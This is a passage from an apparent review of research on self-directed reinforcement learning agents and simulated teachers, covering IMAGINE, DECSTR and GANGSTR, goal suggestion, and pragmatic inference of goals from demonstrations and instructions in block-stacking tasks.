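Another approach, used in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), is to score each supposed failure with the current success test and discard those that look most like successes. This is the closest to IMAGINE's situation, because the test also compares states with sentences. The procedure should work well if the agent learned an accurate test before its teacher became selective. If the test is already inaccurate, the mislabelled scenes no longer look like successes, so the procedure will keep them.

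An agent could also reason about why the teacher spoke. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) uses this kind of pragmatic inference to work out what a speaker values from their instructions and descriptions. Such an agent might conclude that the teacher skipped the food because growing the cat was the better lesson. Like the pragmatic learners in the formal models, it would do badly if it misjudged how the teacher chooses what to describe.

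The IMAGINE experiments tested only explicit negatives, in the arrangement with one true and one false sentence. An easier solution for a simulated partner, which the experiments did not test, would be to list every true outcome and separately mark one as worth practising. The full list would train the success test, and the mark would affect only the choice of goals. A human partner would find it tedious to recite thirteen true sentences after every attempt.

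### An agent that already knows what success is

DECSTR, the block-stacking agent that Akakzia and colleagues built, avoids the conflict because it tests success using fixed spatial relations rather than descriptions. The agent learns to build all 35 possible patterns before it receives any language input.

A scripted partner starts describing what the agent does only after that. After each episode, the partner mentions one change, such as red now being above green. The agent collects 5,000 records, each with a starting pattern, a sentence and a final pattern. It uses them to train a second network that proposes goal patterns for a given starting pattern and sentence. The agent still judges its results with the same test as before.

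The partner in DECSTR thus leaves out most of what is true, but this does little harm. For a given start and sentence, the records contained on average a fifth of the patterns that would fit. The trained network still found at least 90% of the fitting patterns, and at least 93% of its proposals were correct, even for sentences it had not seen in training. The agent carried out the 102 sentences successfully 89% of the time on the first attempt and 99% within five.

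The partner's omissions are harmless because the agent never stores them as failures, but a biased partner could still skew how DECSTR interprets a sentence. If the partner said "put red close to green" only when the blocks formed a pyramid, the network would mostly propose pyramids. If the partner used "close" for blocks that were far apart, the agent would learn to separate blocks when asked to put them close together. In both cases, the agent would aim for the wrong pattern, although it would recognise that pattern correctly.

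Akakzia and colleagues also trained an agent that took the sentences directly as goals, as IMAGINE does. It succeeded on 76% of instructions and never learned to stack, which favours learning skills before language, at least for stacking. However, they gave this agent a perfect success test and no ability to invent goals, so the comparison does not measure the risks of learning a success test from a partner.

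| What a partner might try to change | IMAGINE | DECSTR |
|---|---|---|
| Which states count as success | Yes, through descriptions | No |
| Which goals the agent can choose | Yes, by describing new outcomes | Only by arranging the blocks at the start |
| What a sentence means | Yes, and the success test changes with it | Yes, but only after the agent has learned its skills |
| The label for a true outcome, by not mentioning it | Yes, if the agent already knows the goal | No |

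IMAGINE's learned test looks at objects one at a time, so it cannot represent a relation between two of them. However often a partner says "the blue block is next to the red block", the test cannot learn what "next to" means. DECSTR has that relation built in, and the IMAGINE paper suggests adding relations between objects as future work.

The two designs also respond differently when a partner changes what it describes. If an IMAGINE partner stopped mentioning "grow red cat", the agent's test for that goal would gradually come to reject successes, because every later success would count as a failure. The agent would still keep choosing the goal, since nothing in the procedure removes a sentence from its list. In DECSTR, a partner cannot use descriptions to make any pattern less rewarding. A partner therefore has more influence over an IMAGINE agent, including influence it does not intend.

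IMAGINE's partner adapts the scene to the agent's chosen goal, and DECSTR's sometimes starts the agent with blocks already stacked. DECSTR learned significantly less well without this help. But both partners follow fixed scripts, and neither predicts what the learner will infer from a description or chooses its words accordingly, so neither is a pedagogical teacher in the strict sense. The experiments show how descriptions can affect an agent, but they don't test the benefits of choosing those descriptions well.

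Both systems date from 2020, although DECSTR appeared at a conference in 2021. Its successor, GANGSTR, replaced language with suggested goals. IMAGINE's designers avoided pretrained language models because they wanted to imitate a child who starts without words. In their 2022 paper on culture, Colas and colleagues cited early work that used such a model to suggest goals in the video game Minecraft. Later agents also use language models to judge success. A model trained on text about growing plants already captures some of what the words mean, so a partner would correct an existing success test rather than supply the first one.

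## Simulated teachers that suggest goals

A partner can also suggest what the agent should try next without changing how the agent judges success. In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) built a simulated teacher that does this and varied how often it stepped in, from never to every episode. Their learner is GANGSTR, the successor to DECSTR. Sigaud and colleagues compare the results to guided play.

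### Five blocks and a graph of moves

GANGSTR controls a simulated robot arm in front of five blocks. As in DECSTR, a goal is a pattern of yes-or-no values, three for each pair of blocks. The ten pairs give 30 values and about a billion combinations, of which the arm can physically produce around 70,000. Every episode begins with all the blocks unstacked on the table, without the ready-made stacks that DECSTR's partner provided.

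As it explores, GANGSTR builds a graph of the patterns it has produced. An arrow connects two patterns if moving a single block turns one into the other, and each arrow is labeled with an estimate of how often the agent succeeds at that move. The agent estimates its chance of completing a longer route by multiplying the estimates along it. A route of three moves that each succeed 90% of the time has about a 73% chance of success, so it is safer than a route of two moves with success rates of 90% and 50%, which has a 45% chance. In tests, GANGSTR takes the safest route in its graph. In training, it also tries some of the shortest routes, which improves its estimates for them.

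A graph of every transition the agent made could contain more than 500,000 arrows, most based on too few attempts to be reliable. This is one reason GANGSTR keeps only single-block moves. It also treats the blocks as interchangeable, so putting red on blue provides evidence about putting green on yellow in an equivalent scene. Five blocks can swap places in 120 ways, so each estimate can draw on up to 120 times as much experience.

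### A lesson about a stack of five

The teacher is a program with its own graph. Akakzia and colleagues generated this graph by starting with five separate blocks on an imaginary grid and recording the patterns that result from moving one block at a time. The teacher also keeps an exact list of the patterns the learner has produced. It can compare this list with its graph to find a "frontier" goal, which the learner has already reached, and a "beyond" goal, which the learner has never reached but is only one move away.

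Suppose the agent has stacked the red, blue, green and yellow blocks but has never put the white block on top. A lesson could go as follows.

1. The teacher proposes the stack of four, its frontier goal.
2. The agent plans a route through its own graph, from a stack of two to a stack of three and then four, and tries to follow it. If it fails, the lesson ends there.
3. If the stack of four is standing, the teacher proposes the stack of five. The agent has only one block left to place.
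4. Suppose the white block slides off. The agent stores the two goals as a pair.
5. In episodes without the teacher, the agent rehearses a stored pair half the time and otherwise picks at random from the patterns it has discovered. When it draws this pair, it builds the stack of four and then tries for five again.
6. Once an attempt succeeds, the stack of five enters both the agent's graph and the teacher's list. The agent can now choose it like any other goal, and the teacher has no further reason to propose it as a discovery.

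The agent can aim for a stack it has never built because its success test, like DECSTR's, works for any pattern. But an untaught GANGSTR aims only for patterns it has already produced. To discover a stack of five, it would have to happen to put the last block on top while pursuing another goal.

This teacher acts only on the repertoire of goals and the time spent on each, which are two of the four places where a partner can act. The success test stays the same, and the teacher gives no bonuses. It expresses its goals in the same 30 values the agent uses, so the agent has nothing to infer. The teacher adapts its suggestions to what the learner has done but doesn't predict what the learner will conclude from them, so it isn't a pedagogical teacher in the strict sense.

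### How much teaching the agent needed

Akakzia and colleagues tested the agent on 11 classes of patterns that people could easily describe, such as a stack of four, or a small pyramid beside a stack of two. In each test, the agent attempted 24 patterns from every class, 264 in all, and its score was the average of the 11 success rates. The researchers trained five copies of each version of the agent, each with a different random seed.

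| Share of taught episodes | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Failed to master the most complex classes |
| 0.1% | Began to master some of them |
| 0.2% | Learned patterns from all 11 classes |
| 5% and 20% | Learned faster than the agent with 100% |
| 100% | Learned more slowly than with 5% or 20%, but still did far better than the untaught agent |

Every taught agent beat the untaught one by more than 30%. Teachers helped agents both discover patterns and learn to build them. The untaught agent never discovered stacks of four or five. It did discover two separate stacks of two, and a pyramid beside a stack of two, but couldn't learn to build them reliably. Success with these patterns began to rise only when a teacher proposed them, presumably because the frontier goal gave the agent an easy starting point.

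Akakzia and colleagues tested 11 classes of patterns, none with more than 120 patterns. Together, the classes contain at most 1,320 patterns, less than 2% of the 70,000 that the arm can produce. The researchers chose these classes because they are interesting to people, and left out many less tidy arrangements. The tests therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that teaching in 0.2% of episodes is enough to master all possible patterns.

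The agent with 20% teaching also needed less than that over the full training run. By about 30% of the way through, the teacher had no undiscovered patterns left to propose, and the agent continued alone. If a fifth of episodes were lessons until then, lessons made up only about 6% of all episodes.

### What the teacher adds to practice

Rehearsal mattered most when lessons were rare. Without it, the agent taught in 0.2% of episodes struggled, while the agent taught in 20% still reached its best performance, but more slowly. With rehearsal, an agent can follow one failed lesson with many attempts of its own at the same pair of goals, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat the lesson.

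The researchers also tested whether the agent could do without a teacher if it chose its practice goals more cleverly. One version favoured goals on which it was making progress, and had the advantage of knowing which of the 11 test classes each pattern belonged to. It did better than an agent that chose at random, but worse than the agent taught in 0.2% of its episodes. Another version used three networks to estimate its prospects for each goal, and favoured goals for which their estimates differed. It did no better than choosing at random.

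Both versions choose only among patterns that the agent has already discovered. Measures of progress can also steer an agent away from the most useful starting points. Once the agent reliably builds stacks of three, it makes no more progress on them, and DECSTR's formula would give them a score of zero. But the agent has to start from a stack of three to discover a stack of four.

The comparison doesn't show that the agent needs a social partner, though. Unlike the other methods, the teacher has information about which undiscovered pattern is one move away. Its map comes from a simple rule about moving blocks between columns, and an agent could conceivably apply a similar rule to its own discoveries, much as IMAGINE recombines sentences. None of the comparison agents could invent neighbouring patterns, so we can't tell how much of the teacher's advantage an agent with that ability would match.

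The teacher's suggestions, such as building a stack of five, are also of little use to an agent that can't break them into smaller goals. When Akakzia and colleagues removed GANGSTR's graph, so that the agent had to aim directly for the final pattern, its score fell by more than 45%. Restoring only the last intermediate step improved performance by 25%. With two intermediate steps, the agent did as well on average as with the full route, although results varied more between runs.

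### Letting the learner ask for help

In GANGSTR's original experiments, the researchers fixed the share of taught episodes in advance. Akakzia (2022), in *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents*, a doctoral thesis, describes a later version in which the agent decides when to ask for a lesson. It predicts its chance of success on each known goal, measures how much these predictions have changed recently, and averages the changes to get its overall learning progress, LP. The probability that it asks for help is then

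P(ask) = e^(−β × LP).

The constant β controls how readily the agent asks for help. With β at 50, an agent with an average progress of 0.05 would ask in about 8% of episodes, and one whose progress had dropped to 0.01 would ask in about 61%. Asking gives the learner a simple way to communicate with its teacher, which Sigaud and colleagues found missing from earlier autotelic agents. But under this formula, an agent that has mastered everything it knows asks for help just as a stuck one does, because progress is close to zero in both cases.

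The thesis uses ten test classes and adds five values to each pattern, one per block, to show whether that block touches the table. It also reports how many patterns the agents discovered, using two maps. The small map contains 321 patterns: the blocks lying apart, and every single stack of two, three, four or five. The large map contains 12,666 patterns, including all those in the small one.

| Share of taught episodes | Average test success | Small map discovered | Large map discovered |
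|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.001% | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 87% | 66% | 19% |
| 7% | 93% | 97% | 20% |
| 52% | 92% | 99% | 21% |
| 100% | 81% | 22% | 36% |

The teachers' suggestions affected what the agents discovered. The teachers of the partly taught agents used the small map, so they proposed only single stacks, and the agents that had many lessons found nearly all of these. These agents also discovered patterns outside that map. The agent taught in 52% of its episodes found roughly 890 more patterns in the large map than the untaught agent, and only about 290 of these were in the small map. The rest presumably came from its own exploration, which could start from stacks that the untaught agent never built.

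Letting the agent choose when to ask for lessons made little difference. The agent that asked, in 7% of episodes, succeeded in 93% of tests. Agents that received lessons at random, in 6.5% to 9.5% of episodes, succeeded in 91% or 92%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Weak evidence suggests that the agent used its lessons better when it asked for them. Most lessons ended after the frontier goal either way, but the teacher went on to a beyond goal after 25 of every 100 frontier goals when the agent asked, compared with 19 to 23 when lessons came at random.

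Akakzia also compared the taught agents with three kinds of agent that reached a known pattern and then moved at random. One kind picked patterns it had rarely visited, one picked patterns on which it was making progress, and one picked any known pattern. All three did worse than the agent that was taught in 7% of its episodes, finding a few stacks of three but none of the more complex patterns that Akakzia tracked. Starting from a promising pattern is therefore not enough if the agent has nothing specific to try from there.

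### The comparison with guided play

In the original experiment, agents that received lessons in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than agents that received only lessons. Sigaud and colleagues call this "clearly reminiscent" of the view in education research that guided play works better than free play or direct instruction. The thesis results seem consistent with this view, since performance peaks when agents receive lessons in 7% to 52% of episodes.

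However, the fully taught agent in the thesis had a different teacher. According to Akakzia, an agent that only follows suggestions needs the large map, so its teacher used all 12,666 patterns instead of 321. The agent's lower score may come from having many more goals to get through. The agent also discovered more of the large map than any other. The tests favour stacks, since four of the ten classes are single stacks and three others include stacks. A test with more varied patterns might have ranked the agents differently.

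The original experiment doesn't report such a difference between teachers, but its agents differ in what they can practise. An agent rehearses failed lessons only in episodes without the teacher, so one with 100% taught episodes never rehearses them. It also can't practise patterns that its teacher leaves out, including those with no undiscovered neighbours. This lack of practice could explain why it learned more slowly, even if choosing its own goals has no special benefit. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the teacher schedule the same rehearsal and practice that the agent would otherwise choose for itself.

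Another experiment in the thesis gives a different result. Akakzia trained agents on three simulated tasks with goals drawn at random from all those the task allowed, rather than goals chosen for a particular learner. The table shows how often the agents achieved goals drawn in the same way.

| Share of suggested goals | Arm places a block | Hand turns an egg | Hand turns a block |
|---|---|---|---|
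| 0% | 63% | 93% | 53% |
| 5% | 74% | 87% | 50% |
| 10% | 83% | 97% | 51% |
| 20% | 89% | 92% | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 63% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 67% |

In every task, more suggestions either helped or made no clear difference. In the placing task, agents that set all their own goals mostly left the block at table height, and agents with more suggested goals lifted it into the air more often. Agents needed less help to turn the egg because random finger movements already produced many different positions. The tests favour suggested goals because they draw on the same source as the suggestions, but the results show that a moderate share of suggested goals isn't always best.

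GANGSTR's lessons also differ from guided play, in which an adult helps with the child's own project. The teacher replaces the agent's goal with two goals that the teacher has chosen, and the agent pursues them immediately. This is closer to direct instruction, so an agent taught in 20% of its episodes alternates between instruction and free play rather than getting help with a goal it has chosen. The agent also has no interest in its goals that an overbearing teacher could spoil, whereas educators worry about too much instruction partly because it can spoil a child's interest.

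The experiments support a division of labour between teacher and agent. A few of the teacher's suggestions lead the agent to patterns it would probably never find alone, and the agent's own practice turns them into reliable skills. This is useful even if it has little to do with how children learn.

### People and language models in the teacher's place

GANGSTR's lessons would be hard for a human teacher to give, because people can't easily list 30 values for every goal or remember which of thousands of patterns an agent has produced. Akakzia suggests letting people specify only part of a pattern, or say something like "build a pyramid" and have the agent choose a suitable version, as DECSTR does.

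Even these small percentages would mean a lot of work for a human teacher. The training runs in the thesis lasted about 250,000 episodes, so lessons in 0.5% of them would number more than a thousand. A program can easily give that many, but a person who spent one minute on each would need about 20 hours.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) reduces the burden by asking people an easier question. A person sees two situations that a robot has already reached and says which is closer to a target. The system uses these answers to estimate a distance, d, from each situation to the target, and picks a situation to return to with probability proportional to e^(−αd). It then explores at random from there. If two situations have estimated distances of 1 and 3, the system picks the closer one 88% of the time when α is 1, but only 55% of the time when α is 0.1. A low α therefore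 protects the system from bad advice but slows exploration.

This resembles proposing a frontier goal without a beyond goal. Torne and colleagues keep people's answers out of the reward, because mistakes there could teach the robot the wrong behaviour. The robot instead learns how to reach situations through hindsight relabelling, so wrong answers waste its time but don't change what counts as success. More than a hundred people without special training gave feedback through a website, and the method also worked on real robots. These results are good evidence that ordinary people can guide exploration with occasional, unreliable advice. But the designer supplies the target, so the robot isn't choosing its own goals the way GANGSTR does.

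More recent work uses language models to guide a reinforcement learner. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) uses a model's hints to help the learner reach goals, and in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) a model plans goals from a description of the task. A learner given its task this way is not self-directed. Gaven and colleagues' MAGELLAN chooses its own goals, but it has no teacher to suggest them. The closest comparison between taught and untaught versions of a self-directed learner is therefore still the one with GANGSTR.

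A language model could put its suggestions into words and wouldn't need a complete map of the possible patterns, but it might not suggest the goals a person would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models and people choose different goals when they direct their own learning. An agent trained with a language model standing in for a human teacher might therefore practise the wrong things, even if it learned them quickly.

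## Simulated teachers that choose unambiguous demonstrations and instructions

GANGSTR's teacher gives the learner goals in the learner's own encoding, so the learner doesn't have to infer them. A human teacher usually shows or says something, and the learner has to infer the goal from that. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) built a simulated teacher that favours demonstrations that make its goal easy to infer, and a learner that trains itself to infer goals from demonstrations.

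### Two balls and two goals

They first tested the idea on a toy task. An agent picks two balls in turn from a bucket of purple, orange and pink balls. Picking pink then orange, or orange then orange, reaches only goal 1. Picking orange then pink reaches both goal 1 and goal 2, and every other pair reaches neither. A learner that sees a teacher pick orange then pink can't tell from the outcome which goal the teacher had.

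The learner can still estimate the odds by considering how an agent with each goal would act. Let π(a | s, g) be the probability that a policy takes action a in state s when its goal is g. The probability of a whole demonstration under goal g is the product of these action probabilities and the probabilities of the states that follow each action. The state probabilities are the same for every goal, so they cancel out when the learner compares goals. Bayes' rule then gives

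P(g | demonstration) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ, g),

where P(g) is the learner's prior belief in the goal.

Suppose a policy for goal 1 uses its three winning pairs equally often. It picks orange first two-thirds of the time and follows it with pink half the time, so the pair has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A policy for goal 2 has no other option, so the pair has a probability of 1. If the two goals start out equally likely, the learner should believe in goal 2 with probability

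1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

Its best guess is goal 2, and it will be wrong whenever a teacher with goal 1 happens to pick these two balls.

Ideally, the formula would use the teacher's policy, but the learner doesn't know it, so it uses its own. In effect, the learner infers which goal would have made it act as the teacher did. This inference is unreliable early in training, when the learner acts much the same way whatever its goal.

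### A reward for recoverable goals

The teacher could remove the ambiguity by never using orange then pink for goal 1. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues encouraged this while the teacher was learning the task. Whenever it reached its goal, they applied the formula to its actions and gave it a bonus if the formula recovered the right goal. They trained a naive teacher the same way but without the bonus. Ho and colleagues found that people who show a task also favour actions that reveal their goal.

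With the bonus, the teacher always picked pink then orange for goal 1. The formula recovered the goal from all of this teacher's demonstrations, compared with 82% of the naive teacher's.

Goal 2 has no unambiguous demonstration, because the only pair that reaches it also reaches goal 1. But once agents stop using that pair for goal 1, it can indicate goal 2. Whether a demonstration is clear therefore depends on how the teacher would demonstrate its other goals, and the learner has to assume the same convention.

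The learner that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call "pragmatic" earns the same bonus as the teacher on its own successful attempts, so its policy for goal 1 should also drop the ambiguous pair. When it later sees orange then pink, the formula strongly favours goal 2. Because the teacher and the pragmatic learner share this reward, they tend towards the same convention without negotiating it. Together they mastered the task twice as fast as a naive teacher and a literal learner, which uses the formula but doesn't earn the bonus.

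### Demonstrations with three blocks

In the main experiment, each agent controls a simulated robot arm facing three blocks, and the goals are the 35 patterns that DECSTR could build. DECSTR had to match a pattern completely, but here the learner earns a point for each pair of blocks that has the relations the goal requires. Extra relations don't lower the score, so one arrangement can satisfy several goals.

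For example, the red and green blocks might start close together, with the blue block further away. To show "blue close to red", the naive teacher pushed the blue block to the red one. That left all three blocks together, and the teacher gave the same demonstration when its goal was to have all three together. The pedagogical teacher moved the red block to the blue one for the first goal, and pushed the blue block to the red one only for the second.

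Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested 500 cases from a handwritten list of ambiguous situations, each with a starting arrangement and two goals that are easy to confuse. The naive teacher's two demonstrations had indistinguishable results in 64% of cases, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher. This gap is much wider than for ordinary demonstrations because the cases were chosen to be ambiguous. Across all 35 goals, the naive teacher could infer its own goal from 83% of its demonstrations, and the pedagogical teacher from 96%.

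During training, the teacher demonstrates a goal, the learner infers which goal was meant, and the teacher tells it whether it is right. If the learner is right, it stores the demonstration for further training. Either way, it then tries to reach the goal it inferred. Half of its training examples come from demonstrations and half from its own attempts.

The table shows the learner's final score, which is the share of demonstrated goals it identified multiplied by the share of goals it could reach.

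| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 per goal | 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pedagogical teacher's pragmatic learner identified 69% of goals and could reach 89%, compared with 31% and 50% for the naive teacher's literal learner. These figures are averages over five training runs. Multiplying a learner's two percentages to estimate how often it completes both steps assumes that they are independent. If the learner misidentifies the same goals that it can't reach, the product will be too low.

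The learner's bonus helped more than the teacher's when demonstrations were scarce. The two helped about equally at 500 demonstrations per goal, and the teacher's helped more at 1,000. With few demonstrations, the main obstacle may be the learner's poor policy, which it relies on to interpret them. A well-trained learner still faces ambiguous demonstrations, which only the teacher can improve.

"Few" is relative, because 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals adds up to 3,500, which would be a lot of work for a human teacher. With 10 per goal, none of the pairs mastered all the goals.

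Misunderstood demonstrations may be worse than none. Pragmatic learners with a pedagogical teacher learned to reach 90% of goals about twice as fast as an untaught learner, which suggests that the untaught learner eventually reached 90% too. The literal learner with 100 naive demonstrations per goal ended at 50%, possibly because half of its training examples had to come from the few demonstrations it had understood.

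Imitating the teacher can also interfere with identifying its goals. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also trained the pragmatic learner to imitate the teacher's movements, it could reach 52% of goals but identified only 2% of them, about as many as by guessing. Imitation had changed the action probabilities that the formula depends on.

In another experiment, a separate network replaced the formula and learned to predict goals from labelled demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, it identified 68% of the naive teacher's goals and 82% of the pedagogical teacher's. The network received no bonus and didn't use the learner's policy, so clear demonstrations seem to help even a learner that interprets them differently from the teacher. The formula did better than the network throughout, especially with 100 demonstrations per goal.

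### A narrow sense of "pragmatic"

"Pragmatic" means less here than in cognitive science, because this learner has no model of the teacher and doesn't consider whether the teacher is selective. It only learns to act more distinctively for each goal, which makes its own policy more useful for telling goals apart. The teacher has no model of the learner either, and would give a beginner and an expert the same demonstrations. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest adding such models in future work.

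Milli and Dragan worried that a pragmatic robot could interpret a person's actions as a lesson when the person isn't teaching. This narrower mechanism seems less vulnerable to that mistake, since in the block task the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one even with a naive teacher.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows what a model of the teacher could add. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 0.2.

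The person puts a block at the side. Someone building alone would always do this for A and would do it half the time for B, so a literal robot's belief in A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still rates B as more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added the side block, which also makes B, so the person has no way of getting A. A robot that expects the person to anticipate its response infers that anyone who wanted B would have started with the top block, so it builds A.

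The bonus for recoverable goals could lead a robot to the same interpretation by training the robot's own policy for B to start with the top. But this would work only if the person followed the same convention, and a person may not, even though two simulated agents with the same training probably would.

### What counts as success, and what the experiment assumes

The environment's reward determines what the learner counts as success, and the demonstrations don't change that. The bonus only changes how much the learner gains from different ways of succeeding. A fully matched goal earns three points, plus one if the learner's movements reveal the goal, so the learner comes to prefer movements that reveal it.

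This teacher mainly affects how the learner infers a goal from a signal, one of the four places where a partner can act. It also influences practice, since the learner always pursues the goal it has just inferred. It doesn't introduce new goals, because it demonstrates only goals the learner has already discovered. The learner uses GANGSTR's algorithm but, unlike GANGSTR, can't choose what to practise, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a demonstrated goal competes with one of the learner's own.

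The teacher's truthful confirmation also protects the learner from its own mistakes in inferring goals. Even the best pair misidentified 31% of goals after 100 demonstrations per goal, and the worst misidentified 69%. Without confirmation, the learner would store those demonstrations under the wrong goals and train on them. A human teacher could confirm some goals by watching what the robot does next, but because of the same ambiguity, they might approve a result that looks right when the robot was pursuing a different goal.

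The method also relies on the teacher and learner having the same kind of body, because the learner has to calculate how probable each of the teacher's movements would be under its own policy. It couldn't do this for a human hand without some way of translating the hand's movements into its own. The simulated agents also had the same network design and learning algorithm, so they were probably more alike than two robots from different makers would be.

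Finally, like the formal models, the method needs a shared list of goals, and the learner must score every goal on it. Scoring them all is easy with 35 goals but hard with an unlimited number. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggest that a network that predicts goals directly would then be more practical, even though it needed more demonstrations in their test.

### Sentences that fit more than one goal

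Instructions can be ambiguous for the same reason. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) used a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. The learner could put any two blocks together, which gave three possible goals. An instruction could mention only one feature of each block, which allowed 14 sentences. "Put red next to striped" fits one goal, while "put blue next to plain" fits all three.

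| Pair to put together | Valid sentences | Sentences valid only for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain red and striped blue | 8 | 2 |
| Plain red and plain blue | 7 | 3 |
| Plain blue and striped blue | 7 | 3 |

The naive teacher chooses among the valid sentences at random, so even the best possible guesser would identify its goal only about 65% of the time. The pedagogical teacher uses only the eight sentences that each fit exactly one goal.

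To check its interpretation, the learner restates the goal in a new sentence, and the teacher infers a goal from that. If this matches the teacher's goal, the learner practises it. Otherwise the teacher tries another sentence. The check can fail when two misunderstandings cancel out. Suppose the teacher wants the red and striped blocks together and says "blue next to plain". The learner takes this to mean the two plain blocks, one blue and one red, and replies "blue next to red". Because the striped block is also blue, the reply fits the teacher's goal too, so the teacher might confirm it and the learner would then practise the wrong goal.

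The learner keeps a table of how likely it is to use each sentence for each goal, and uses the same table to interpret the teacher. A literal learner never changes this table. After a failed exchange, a pragmatic learner subtracts 0.1 from the probability of its reply for the goal it had inferred, then rescales the rest. If the goal had eight equally likely sentences, the reply's probability would fall from 0.125 to about 0.03. The learner also becomes less likely to infer that goal if the teacher later uses the same sentence.

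This mechanism differs from the bonus in the demonstration study, although both papers use the term pragmatism. It is closer to the usual meaning because the learner adapts to a particular teacher, but the learner still doesn't represent the teacher's reasons for choosing a sentence. The rule can also penalise the wrong step. If the learner misreads the instruction and then restates its mistaken goal clearly, it becomes less likely to use that clear sentence.

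The rule nevertheless worked in this small setting. Pragmatic learners made fewer errors over time, while literal learners kept making them at a constant rate. A pragmatic learner with a pedagogical teacher eventually stopped misunderstanding the teacher. Each adaptation alone also helped the learner master the goals with fewer instructions, and the two together helped most. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the gains are hard to quantify.

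Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested teachers who preferred to mention colour or texture. Literal learners gained little from these teachers, while pragmatic learners did almost as well as with a pedagogical teacher. They describe such teachers as unambiguous to a learner that knows their preference. But a teacher who mentioned only colour would still be ambiguous, since "red next to blue" describes two of the three pairs. The teachers must have used the other feature at least some of the time, but the paper doesn't list their sentences.

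As in the demonstration study, the learner's reward for putting two blocks together stays fixed. Learning a teacher's usage changes which pair the learner tries to put together, but not what counts as "together".

### Showing and telling

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2023) combined demonstrations and instructions in *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language*. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the learner masters its goals sooner.

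| Lessons | Naive teacher, literal learner | Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28.8 | 35.7 |
| Instructions only | 28.3 | 30.6 |
| Demonstrations, then instructions | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| Instructions, then demonstrations | 31.2 | 34.2 |

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues conclude that combining demonstrations and instructions, in either order, works better than using either alone. Their figures support this for the naive teacher. With the pedagogical teacher, however, demonstrations alone beat instructions followed by demonstrations, and demonstrations followed by instructions beat demonstrations alone by only half a point. The table has no error bars, so that half point may be noise. The paper also reports an average benefit of 2 points from pedagogy and pragmatism, whereas the table gives about 3.5.

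If these results hold up, careful demonstrations may provide much of the benefit of adding a second kind of lesson. However, an instruction in this study also gave the learner a sequence of smaller goals to work through, so the comparison isn't purely between action and language.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* simulated a teacher that learned which lessons to give based on how well they worked. Its student had to pick the most valuable of three objects, whose value depended on colour and shape. The teacher knew what each colour and shape was worth, but not which three objects the student would face. It could send a message in an invented code of 80 symbols or show examples of good choices. The teacher and student were neural networks trained together from scratch, and both received more reward when the student chose well.

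Chosen examples taught the student more than random ones, and two were enough for most of the benefit. Examples worked best with three colours and three shapes, and messages worked better with four or more of each. With six of each, there are 518,400 ways to assign the values, and a pair of examples can give only a little information about the assignment.

Messages also remained more useful than examples when the teacher knew less. When the teacher had trained on only 5% of the possible assignments, the student with messages still did well above chance, while the student with examples did no better than chance. The teacher was using only two different messages by then, so each must have conveyed something general, perhaps that certain colours tend to be good, instead of exact values.

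Unlike the block-stacking teacher, this teacher adapts to its student. But two networks that train together can develop a private code, so a lesson that works for this student might mean nothing to another student or to a person.

### Modelling the demonstrator and combining the evidence

Several newer systems learn how a demonstrator moves, whereas the pragmatic learner relied on its own policy. *GRAIL* (2026) trains an imitation policy for each possible goal from demonstrations of that goal, then scores a new, partly observed movement against all the policies. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) also compares observed behaviour with a policy for each goal, and works with continuous movements. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) use a model of typical paths to estimate each goal's probability while a movement is still under way, when the evidence is most ambiguous.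 They tested it on simulated robots and on pedestrian and vehicle paths. These systems recognise goals from a given set and don't learn to pursue them, but an autotelic agent could use one to interpret its teacher.

Another improvement is to infer a person's goal from their words and actions together. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that does this in a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and gems. If a person asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, the direction they are walking can show which one they need. For each possible goal, the assistant multiplies the probability of the person's actions by the probability of their words, which it gets from a language model. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, given its remaining uncertainty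 about the goal.

On average, this assistant gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from actions alone. Human observers of the same scenes averaged 0.67. The person in these problems acts efficiently and doesn't go out of their way to demonstrate anything, so ordinary behaviour can clarify an instruction. Each problem had only four possible gems, and Tan and colleagues note that checking every goal in this way stops working when there are too many.

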